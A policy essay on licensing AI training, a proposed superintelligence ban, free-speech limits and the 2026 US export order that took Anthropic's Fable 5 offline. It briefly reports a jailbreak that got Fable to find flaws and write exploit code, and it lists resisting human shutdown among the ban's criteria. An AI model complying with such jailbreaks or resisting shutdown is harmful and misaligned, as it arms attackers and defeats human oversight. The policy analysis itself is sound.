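For the 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP run, the company could file its plan 30 days ahead and start unless the regulator objected. It would then test the model at 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, around days 29 and 58. Engineers can test a copy of a checkpoint while training continues, so the chips wouldn't have to stand idle. But while a small drug trial protects most people from a bad drug, these tests can't contain a checkpoint that someone has stolen. They could also miss abilities that fine-tuning brings out later.

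**Nuclear power.** A company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to build a power reactor and again to run it, though a single licence can cover both. It has to submit a safety analysis and a plan to protect the site, and the commission stations its own inspectors at working plants. This is the closest precedent for a training licence because officials check security before there is anything to steal. Under a similar licence, an AI developer would have to show that it could protect its model checkpoints before it produced any, and an inspector could monitor the training run on site.

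Nuclear licensing is also slow. The operator of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build and run two new reactors in March 2008 and received its licence in February 2012. If better methods kept halving the compute needed every eight months, as in the RAND figures, a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the time of application would take about 5 × 10²⁴ when the licence was granted 47 months later. That is half the EU's threshold, so anyone could train an equally capable model without notifying the Commission.

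All three regulators also know much more about testing the products they oversee than an AI regulator would. Engineers can measure how much load a wing bears, and doctors can compare patients who took a drug with patients who didn't. Smith wrote in January 2024 that the science of evaluating AI was still at an early stage. Testing has improved since then, but passing a test still doesn't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Until tests can prove this, a training licence can be stricter about things that inspectors can check directly, such as who can access the weights and whether the test environment is isolated.

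### Prohibition

A ban, unlike a licensing system, gives developers no way to apply for permission. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on the most advanced AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It would also cover systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A new federal agency would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that already existed.

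Sanders and Casar would also pause all advanced AI development until the agency had set rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. The bill is not law. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, called it "forthcoming" on September 3, while Crowell & Moring write that the two men introduced it in both houses that month.

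For the company planning its run, the pause is easier to apply than the permanent ban. If officials decided that 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP counted as advanced development, the company would have to wait. The permanent ban depends on what the finished model can do, which the company can't know for certain before training, so it could begin in good faith and discover on day 80 that it had committed a serious crime. A workable ban would need a rule that people can apply in advance, such as a limit on compute or a duty to stop and report when tests reveal certain abilities.

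The ban's reach also depends on which abilities it lists. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill's criteria for superintelligence include speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut the system down. OpenAI's agents had already broken into a secured system in July. If one of these abilities were enough to meet the definition, the ban would cover models that companies already have, and officials would have to decide what to do with the copies of them.

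## The arguments for and against licensing training

No law yet requires a licence to train an AI model. Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) as one way to make developers follow safety standards. Smith recounts that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed a framework for licensing advanced models in the same year. It went further than their 2025 testing bill.

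### The case for asking first

A government can leave many risky activities alone and make whoever causes damage pay for it afterwards. This works only if money can repair the damage, and no court could compensate the victims of an engineered epidemic. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that governments have usually waited for a catastrophe before regulating. For example, the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon. They doubt that society could recover and learn in the same way from an AI system that surpassed human intelligence.

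Developers also bear only part of the cost of an accident or theft. Suppose a training run has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to a disaster that costs $1 trillion, for an expected cost of $1 billion. A company worth $100 billion can lose at most that much, so its own expected loss is $100 million. If extra security would remove the risk for $300 million, it would be worth buying for society as a whole, but the company would lose money by buying it.

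The mismatch may be even greater when a model is stolen, because the developer keeps its own copy and a court might not hold the developer liable for what the thief does. Compulsory insurance could in principle correct the mismatch, but Lorica (2026) asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* how insurers would price risks that are hard to measure and have little history.

A regulator can also refuse permission more easily before a model is trained than after. A company that has already spent $417 million on chips will fight hard to sell the model, and if the regulator stands firm, somebody still has to guard the model file. Smith adds that a rival country could steal a model trained in a data centre with poor security, whatever the rules on release.

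This case depends heavily on the 1-in-1,000 chance, which is an invented number. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected cost would be $10 million and the extra security would be a waste of money. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that the incidents the leading developers had recently disclosed involved no widespread deaths and no damage above $1 billion. That is compatible with either figure, because even at 1 in 1,000 per run, a disaster would probably not have happened yet.

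### Restraint between rivals

In November 2026, Craig Martin and Michael J. Kelly extended the argument from companies to countries in two articles for the online forum Just Security. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain development and deployment in ways that permit verification, reporting and independent audits.

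A simple game with invented payoffs shows why the first claim needs the second. Each country gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If racing alone is worth 4, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. But an unsafe model could also harm the country that built it, so racing alone may be worth only 2. If *p* is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back is then the better choice when

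$$3p > 2p + (1 - p)$$

which means when *p* is above one half. Inspections and audits can raise *p*, and a training licence could help with them, because a government that approves every large run at home has a list of runs to show the other side. No amount of inspection makes restraint rational if racing alone really is worth 4, though a treaty with penalties might. Much therefore depends on whether leaders in Washington and Beijing believe that a dangerous model would endanger its own makers.

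Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed something close to a licence on November 30. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, he wants companies to assess the risks before they train an advanced model, and the government to be able to block models it considers unsafe after independent tests. A duty to assess risks is weaker than a requirement for approval, because the company still decides whether to start training. Amodei also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. He said Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which suggests that a leading company can tolerate a wait of this length. Representative Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, replied that slowing down was not enough.

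### Would a licence work at all?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject licensing in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, an AI as Normal Technology essay written when GPT-4 was among the leading models. They argue that malicious developers would ignore the requirement. Governments could monitor data centres for large training runs, but training keeps getting cheaper, so they would need increasingly intrusive surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation.

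Their example is Falcon, one of the most capable open models of the day, which its developer trained on 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days. Renting one such chip from Amazon cost between $1.44 and $4.10 an hour:

$$384 \times 60 \times 24 = 552{,}960 \text{ chip-hours}$$

The run would have cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at those prices. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that it cost less than $1 million because bulk buyers pay less.

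Falcon is no longer a good guide to frontier runs, if it ever was. Even if each chip had worked as fast as Meta's newer H100s, training Falcon would have used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the usual American threshold of 10²⁶, so a licence requirement with that threshold would not have applied to it. A run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP costs roughly 180 to 520 times as much and needs a site that is hard to hide.

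Kapoor and Narayanan make a better argument from the falling cost of training. They cite the finding that training an image classifier to a fixed standard took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012. At that rate, a model that costs $417 million to train today would cost $1 million in about 11 years. It would take about six years if the compute needed halves every eight months, as in the RAND figures, and 18 months if it falls 60-fold a year, the fastest rate Barnett cites. Cheaper chips would shorten all three periods.

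Licensing can delay the spread of a given ability but can't prevent it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a compute threshold might make licensing more feasible, but think it would gain "a few years of time" at most. That delay could be very useful against hacking, because software companies can use the best models to find and repair flaws before criminals have anything comparable. It would help less against engineered viruses unless governments used it to build up defences such as vaccines.

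Foreign developers could shorten the delay further. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* puts China's best models only months behind America's, and most of them are open-weight. The article concludes that permanently blocking the release of American models is unworkable, and the same argument applies to blocking their training. The argument is much less persuasive against a licence that requires good security, because a thief who copies a checkpoint can wipe out a lead of several months in a day.

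Mint also warns that holding back finished models would give great power to the few people with access and cause a shock when everyone else got them. Refusing permission to train a model avoids the first problem, because there is no finished model for a few people to use. It doesn't entirely avoid the second, since a long halt could still end in a sudden jump.

### Judging a model before it exists

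An official can't certify from the plan for a training run that the model will be harmless. Smith acknowledges that even the leading developers discover new abilities and safety problems after releasing a model.

But regulators may be able to estimate roughly how dangerous a planned model will be. Ball opposes licensing in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, but he writes that Claude Mythos Preview was about on trend for a model of its size and training compute. If he is right, a regulator could require security that matches the estimated danger. For example, it could demand RAND's fourth security level for any training run likely to produce a model better at hacking than Mythos.

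The regulator could also check the developer's security before the training run, as in nuclear licensing. Lorica, who is cautious about new regulation, considers the proposals on training security the least controversial of those he reviewed. It makes sense to license the developer's site and staff at this stage, and to judge the model only once it can be tested.

### Protection for the largest companies

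Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. If thousands of apps depend on one model, attackers can exploit the same flaw in all of them, and every employer may reject a job applicant whom the model rates poorly. The few providers would also influence what people may say in conversations with AI, and perhaps what they think. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the lobbying for licences a form of regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. They would rather have a diverse group of academics, companies and non-profits develop and test advanced models.

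At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $139 million. A $10 million licence application would add 7% to that, but it would be several times the cost of training Falcon. A licence with a high compute threshold would therefore affect only developers who could afford it, and most start-ups already cannot afford frontier training.

A long wait for a training license is more dangerous to a newcomer than a fee. An established company can sell its current model while it waits for permission to train the next one, but a newcomer may have nothing to sell. If the newcomer has reserved 100,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour, it loses $4.8 million a day, or $144 million over a 30-day review. Newcomers should therefore be able to apply before they commit to the chips, and the regulator should have to decide by a deadline.

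A government could also use licences to increase competition. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would let chartered companies own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both, and would keep them out of search and social media. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal is still a framework and doesn't define an "AI company". Congress would have to approve the charter of any company worth $1 billion or more, which would give the company a strong reason to lobby and give politicians a lot of power over it.

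Deadlines and thresholds don't remove the risk that licence holders will capture the regulator. A regulator with five licence holders will be in contact with them every week, but may never hear from a company that decided not to apply.

### Regulating uses instead

Some people would regulate what people do with models instead of the models themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that supporters of this approach want developers to be free to experiment, while supporters of rules for models want a few developers to bear the burden of regulation so that users can be free. It adds that rules on use can be as onerous as rules on models, and often more so.

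Rules on use are probably better than training licences for lending or hiring, where banks and employers want to stay within the law and a regulator can inspect their decisions. But such rules can't replace licences, because they are a poor defence against theft. Someone who copies a model's weights hasn't used the model yet, and an American ban on AI-assisted hacking won't deter a foreign intelligence service. Licences can't replace rules on use either, because they wouldn't have stopped the spies who used Claude through ordinary accounts.

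### Finding people who can do the job

Smith, who favours considering licences, admits that machine learning experts work mostly in industry and universities and that the federal government lacks them. He suggests contractors could fill part of the gap. Lorica expects agencies to struggle to hire these experts.

Ball argues that the problem goes beyond hiring, because the risks of a general-purpose technology are too varied for any single licensing body to master. This is a strong objection to an agency that must judge biology, hacking, persuasion and every future danger before approving a model. It is weaker against one that checks whether a developer can keep its model weights secure, because governments already employ people who protect secrets and computer networks.

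Private bodies could do some of the regulating. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an organisation modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves. This would bring in experts quickly, but they would be regulating their own industry. Lorica recalls that before the financial crisis, credit-rating agencies were paid by the banks selling mortgage securities and gave top grades to bad ones. He prefers independent standards like those of Underwriters Laboratories, which has a long tradition of testing how products fail. Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency.

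Without a licensing agency, officials may still intervene, but with worse tools. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) blames Washington's reliance on emergency export controls and private pressure on the lack of a trusted review process.

### Is a licence to train a limit on free speech?

An American developer that was refused a licence could argue that the refusal violated the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to abridge freedom of speech. A court would first have to decide whether the licensing law restricts speech.

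Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used in training but not the weights. Engineers write these algorithms in a readable programming language, discuss them and teach them to students. Nobody discusses a trillion weights one by one, and the weights control what a machine does without expressing an idea to another person.

The distinction comes from *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a case about a researcher who needed an export licence to publish his encryption program. The courts sided with him because he used the code to communicate with other researchers. But the appeals court distinguished such code from "object code", which only a machine reads, and Mark and Scher compare the weights to object code. A language model's whole function is to produce text, so a developer could challenge the comparison by arguing that the weights can't be separated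 from the expression they make possible.

If a rule restricts speech, the legal test it must pass depends on the kind of restraint. To forbid a newspaper to publish something, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", in the words of the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. Secrecy rules for AI research might have to pass this test. A licensing scheme usually faces a milder one, which requires clear standards, a prompt decision and access to a court, and puts the burden on the government to justify a refusal.

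The court would then choose a standard of review. If the rule depends on what a model says, the court may apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. A law that applies regardless of content need only pass intermediate scrutiny, which requires an important interest and a rule substantially related to it. The four safeguards are also unnecessary if the law regulates only the time, place and manner of speech.

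A licence that depends on how a model answers questions about viruses might face strict scrutiny. One that depends on locked server rooms and isolated networks would have a much better chance of facing only intermediate scrutiny, which is more lenient, and a court might decide that it doesn't restrict speech at all. A developer could still argue that it does, because the developer can't publish a model it isn't allowed to make.

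Mark and Scher believe that a well-designed scheme could survive even strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government bar a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think that case is closer to the risk of AI helping someone build a biological weapon than to the risk of a model escaping human control. Lower courts have also upheld rules on software that gives stock advice or helps people make untraceable guns.

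Scher and Mark both want restrictions on dangerous models, and Scher works at the same institute as Barnett and Rahman, so they read the law sympathetically. They acknowledge that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, or what protection a language model's output has. They advise legislators to assume strong protection. They also argue that Congress would have to pass a new statute, because an agency can't claim such a large power under an old one.

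If training counts as protected speech, the safeguards affect which kind of licence is possible. Nuclear regulators make the applicant prove that a plant is safe and can take years to decide. A similar licence for AI could fail to meet the safeguards on both burden of proof and promptness. The 30-day rule for drug trials fits the safeguards better.

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, the Cato Institute argues for clear thresholds and a judge's involvement because it expects presidents to use any wide discretion arbitrarily. Anthropic's draft bill goes furthest in this direction. As Baker Botts describes it, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of disaster. But a government that has to show near-term danger will rarely be able to stop a training run before it starts,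 because the model's abilities can only be forecast at that point.

### Which objections are fatal

Most of these objections apply to some forms of licensing but not to every workable one, so they don't defeat licensing itself. The limits of prediction and the shortage of experts are good reasons not to license models on the basis of their future behaviour, but a regulator can still inspect a developer's security. A high threshold and a short deadline for decisions would spare most newcomers, and the deadline would also help defend the licence in court. The case for regulating uses shows only that a licence is insufficient on its own.

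Falling training costs are a more serious objection. They defeat any licence meant to keep an ability out of dangerous hands permanently, and if costs fall 60-fold each year, even a temporary licence might not be worthwhile. A ruling that training is fully protected speech could also end licensing in the United States, although existing cases make such a ruling unlikely for a rule about security. The danger of regulatory capture is harder to assess, because no design removes it and nobody knows how large it would be, but a licence with few conditions gives officials and companies less to bargain over.

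Congress could require companies to secure their model weights without creating a licensing office. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, suggests a law that would bar companies from training more powerful models until they fix the weaknesses that may let China steal their weights. He thinks popular measures of this kind could win 70 or more votes in the Senate, where 67 are enough to override a presidential veto. But someone would still have to decide whether a company had fixed the weaknesses. If the company decides, the law amounts to a safety plan backed by a penalty. If an inspector must agree before training begins, the law effectively requires a licence.

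## How the United States came to control model releases in 2026

In the summer of 2026, officials in Washington decided when two American companies could offer their newest models to the public. Congress had passed no law for this purpose, and President Trump had just signed an order that disclaimed any compulsory licensing. The officials controlled the release of finished models and access to them but not training, so both companies could start new training runs without permission.

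### A voluntary scheme

Anthropic itself imposed the first restriction in April, when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of the model's hacking abilities. A few outsiders reportedly gained access through a contractor.

On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model was covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before any other partner received it. Officials and the developer would then choose the first "trusted partners" together.

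Section 3(c) rules out reading that part of the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials still had their powers under other laws, and ten days later they used one of them.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive work. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report that quotes the letter, Anthropic needed a licence before it gave either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and it risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

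According to Mondaq, the company had 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick didn't explain in his letter why the restriction was necessary. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's side, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. In his account, a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown that users could "jailbreak" Fable, or get past its safeguards with the right prompts. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Sacks says it refused. He said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". Another official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

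Anthropic disputed the danger in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company said Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and all of them succeeded. If these tests are right, withdrawing Fable denied attackers very little that they couldn't get from other models.

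However, these are Anthropic's own tests, and the government hasn't published an assessment to compare with them. Officials may also have worried about what the next jailbreak would let people do. Anthropic itself had warned that somebody would probably get past most of the safeguards eventually. That worry could justify restricting Fable, but it is a weaker reason for restricting Mythos 5, which only chosen partners could use and some of them needed to protect their systems.

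Anthropic trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees, and on June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

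### How an export rule can reach Americans

Export controls normally govern what leaves the country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of goods, software and technology that need an export licence. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments review licence applications but not necessarily these letters. S&P Global (2026) reports that the June letter had no such review.

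A company can "export" technology without sending it abroad. Under the rule on deemed exports, an engineer in California who shows controlled technology to a Canadian colleague has exported it to Canada, unless the colleague is also an American citizen or a permanent resident. Because Lutnick's order included deemed exports, it covered foreign customers living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that those employees might include researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

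The order didn't forbid Americans to use Fable, but Anthropic couldn't separate them from foreign users at such short notice, so shutting down the model was the only safe way to comply. The company says Fable was available to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign and a hasty check caught 99%, a million foreign users would still have had access, and each could have exposed Anthropic to penalties.

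The legal argument depends on treating access to a model as an export, even though the weights stay on the company's servers. If the order had covered only the weights, customers could have kept using Fable, and only foreign employees who handled the weights would have needed licences.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a question "releases" the technology behind the answer. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology alone isn't a release. Its rule on deemed exports also exempts object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could argue that distillation makes access equivalent to release, but a rival who distils a model, like an engineer working back from object code, has to extract its abilities laboriously from the outside.

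*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, adds that BIS had concluded in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that export controls did not cover remote use of cloud software. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to bring remote access under these controls, which would have been largely unnecessary if BIS already had the power. Lutnick also relied on a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia to restrict foreigners from every country.

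Rozenshtein still considers the legal basis plausible. Export rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might count as technology. That theory supports a ban on dangerous answers better than a ban on the whole model, unless the filters are too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest.

No court decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access was restored (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026)).

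### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices asked the company to limit the model to partners approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first request of its kind. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it gave about 20 approved companies a preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). But it said in its announcement that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default" (Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6*).

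The administration gave its "green light" on July 7 (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)), and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made many changes during talks with officials. Those officials included Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026).

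OpenAI could in principle have refused the request, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. According to S&P Global, when a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate, he replied that developers now knew his bureau could restrict their models if they ignored the voluntary scheme.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but still hadn't published it on October 13. That day, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a ban could keep the UK's AI Security Institute from testing American models before release.

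On September 29 Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Congress had not passed a law on model releases by December 2.

### What other existing powers could do

Export control is one of several older powers that a president might use. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written before these events, reviews them and concludes that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation. Existing powers could provide parts of one.

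| Power | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Require a licence for foreign access to technology | Generally don't cover software that anyone may freely download |
| Defense Production Act: information | Make developers report on training, security and tests | Gives officials information, not a veto |
| Defense Production Act: priorities and allocations | Put government orders first and, in theory, direct chips to approved developers | No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War |
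| Defense Production Act: voluntary agreements | Protect companies from antitrust suits when they agree on safety standards or a slower pace | Doesn't bind a company that stays out |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings in which foreigners have an interest | Doesn't allow controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers |

In 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers to report their largest training runs. The Act's allocation power comes closest to a licence to train, because officials could try to use it to reserve scarce chips for developers who met certain conditions, or to order other developers to put different work first. The memorandum describes this as an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act, and an unlikely one. During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials used the priorities power to get more masks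 and ventilators made, but they didn't use the allocation power. Any new use would also depend on Congress keeping the Act in force, because its 2019 renewal ran only until September 2025.

The exemption for published software leaves a large gap in export control. Lutnick could force Fable offline because Anthropic hosted it. If Anthropic had published the weights, he would have had a weaker legal case, and no company could have switched off the copies.

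### Licensing without a statute

Lutnick's letter explicitly required a licence for foreign access. OpenAI had no legal duty to wait for permission, but it did so and accepted conditions, so the practical effect was similar. In both cases, the companies needed permission to give people access to models they had already trained.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which Conner also wrote, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only because the export order implicitly threatens every developer that declines to take part. The think tank opposes much of what Trump does, but critics with other priorities agree with parts of its case. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market group R Street, asks whether the government can now shut down an American model whenever someone reports a flaw. Transformer, which favours stronger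 oversight of AI, calls the result the worst version of a licensing regime.

The critics object most strongly to the lack of published criteria. A developer can't design a model to pass a secret test or show that officials have applied it unfairly. Anthropic had worked with the government on testing Fable's safeguards before release, but the government still ordered it to suspend access three days after the launch. The company warned in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that removing a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

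Courts offered developers little protection in practice. Legion could sue, but 18 days was too short to get a ruling, and the government ended the dispute by lifting the order. Trump's order creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer that joins the voluntary framework can't sue under the order to make officials finish their review in 30 days.

Officials have a reasonable argument for acting quickly. If a model gave ordinary users a working cyberweapon, the government couldn't wait months for a new rule, and publishing its evidence might teach others the technique. Several critics accept this. The Center for American Progress writes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model. Transformer agrees that private companies shouldn't decide alone which risks everyone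 else must bear. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law.

### Favouring allies and punishing opponents

An official who can approve a release can also demand something in return. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. He could also delay a company's model while approving one from a competitor that his family has invested in, or secretly demand that a model give answers he likes. Any of these would be wrongful control, and none would require the president to hold a copy of the weights.

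Nobody has shown that officials did any of this in 2026, but people had reason to suspect a grudge. The Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic over limits on military use, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. Rozenshtein cites a report that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

The government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that it wasn't acting simply out of hostility to Anthropic. Amazon's reported role is also evidence of this, since Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had little to gain from harming the company. By the government's account, Anthropic refused a request to fix or withdraw its model, while OpenAI cooperated. That could explain why Anthropic received a binding order and OpenAI only a request, but so could hostility to Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell which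 explanation is right without seeing the standard that officials applied.

A government can also put heavy pressure on a company without winning in court. A company that earns $5 billion a year from one model loses about $247 million if that model is off the market for 18 days. This gives it a strong reason to settle, and the public may never learn all the terms. In his letter of June 26, Lutnick mentioned that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases, but he gave no details (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). Anthropic later announced that it would give officials earlier access to models, dedicated staff and significant computing power for testing and research. These are sensible contributions to safety, but it is hard to know how freely a company makes them while its product is banned.

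The list of approved partners is a second way to show favour. About 20 companies could use GPT-5.6 nearly two weeks before their competitors. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list for Mythos 5 at any time, so a hospital or bank that criticised the administration could fear losing a tool it relied on for security.

### Proposed safeguards

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to require disclosure whenever the government restricts a model, guarantee access to the courts and perhaps give itself the power to override the restriction. These protections would apply whichever law officials used. Otherwise, a president could avoid a carefully limited AI statute by sending another export letter.

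Before the June order, Amodei had proposed making the power to block a model depend on a third party's assessment, with protections against political favouritism. An outside assessment would have helped in June, when the government and Anthropic disagreed about a technical question that others could have tested.

Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says the jailbreak in Amazon's report would score low on added ability because weaker models could do the same things. Developers have an interest in low scores, so an independent body should do the scoring if a ban depends on the result.

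Even without a new law, BIS could publish technical criteria for the models that concern it. Mayer Brown suggests using an existing temporary category on the export control list, which would make the rules more predictable by showing all developers where the limit is. It wouldn't settle whether remote access is an export.

A time limit on an order would help only if it were short or officials had to justify the order while it was in force. A provisional order under the proposed FRONTIER Act could have kept Fable offline for 45 days instead of 18, but the Act would also have let Anthropic make Lutnick defend his evidence at a quick hearing.

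## Rules for keeping, changing and sharing a trained model

People can use a model for years after its training ends. In that time, an engineer can copy it, a customer can fine-tune it and a partner can pass it to a contractor, all without starting a training run large enough to need a licence. Permission to train was no longer the issue by the time the US government forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

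A government that wants to control a finished model needs rules for storing the weights, changing them, giving people access and deleting them. It also has to decide whether developers may publish the weights, because publication makes the other rules very hard to enforce.

### Storing the weights

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for every model with systemic risk. A code of practice that the European Commission (2025) published describes one way to provide it. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

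A developer that follows the code first writes down which attackers it intends to stop. The list must include insiders and outsiders who don't work for a government, so the explicit minimum is close to the third of RAND's five security levels. It must also plan for any other attackers it expects. For a leading model, these would presumably include foreign intelligence services.

The code then sets out how to protect unreleased weights. The developer keeps a register of every device and place that holds a copy, and its systems raise an alert if someone copies the weights to a device it doesn't manage. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only into temporary memory.

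The developer decides who may handle a copy of the model. It has to restrict access to the people and programs that need it, review their permissions at least every six months, and check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could read or alter the weights. It may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same aim, if it explains why to the EU's AI Office. But no official approves the people or companies that hold copies. A government that wanted to choose the holders would have to require a licence for possessing a model as well as for training one.

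These duties last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, according to *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the code. The only exemption is for a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one open-weight model. This makes sense if a thief could download something better, but the wording is unclear about a model that is weaker overall yet better at designing viruses. A company in Beijing can also reduce the security duties of developers in Europe by publishing a strong open-weight model.

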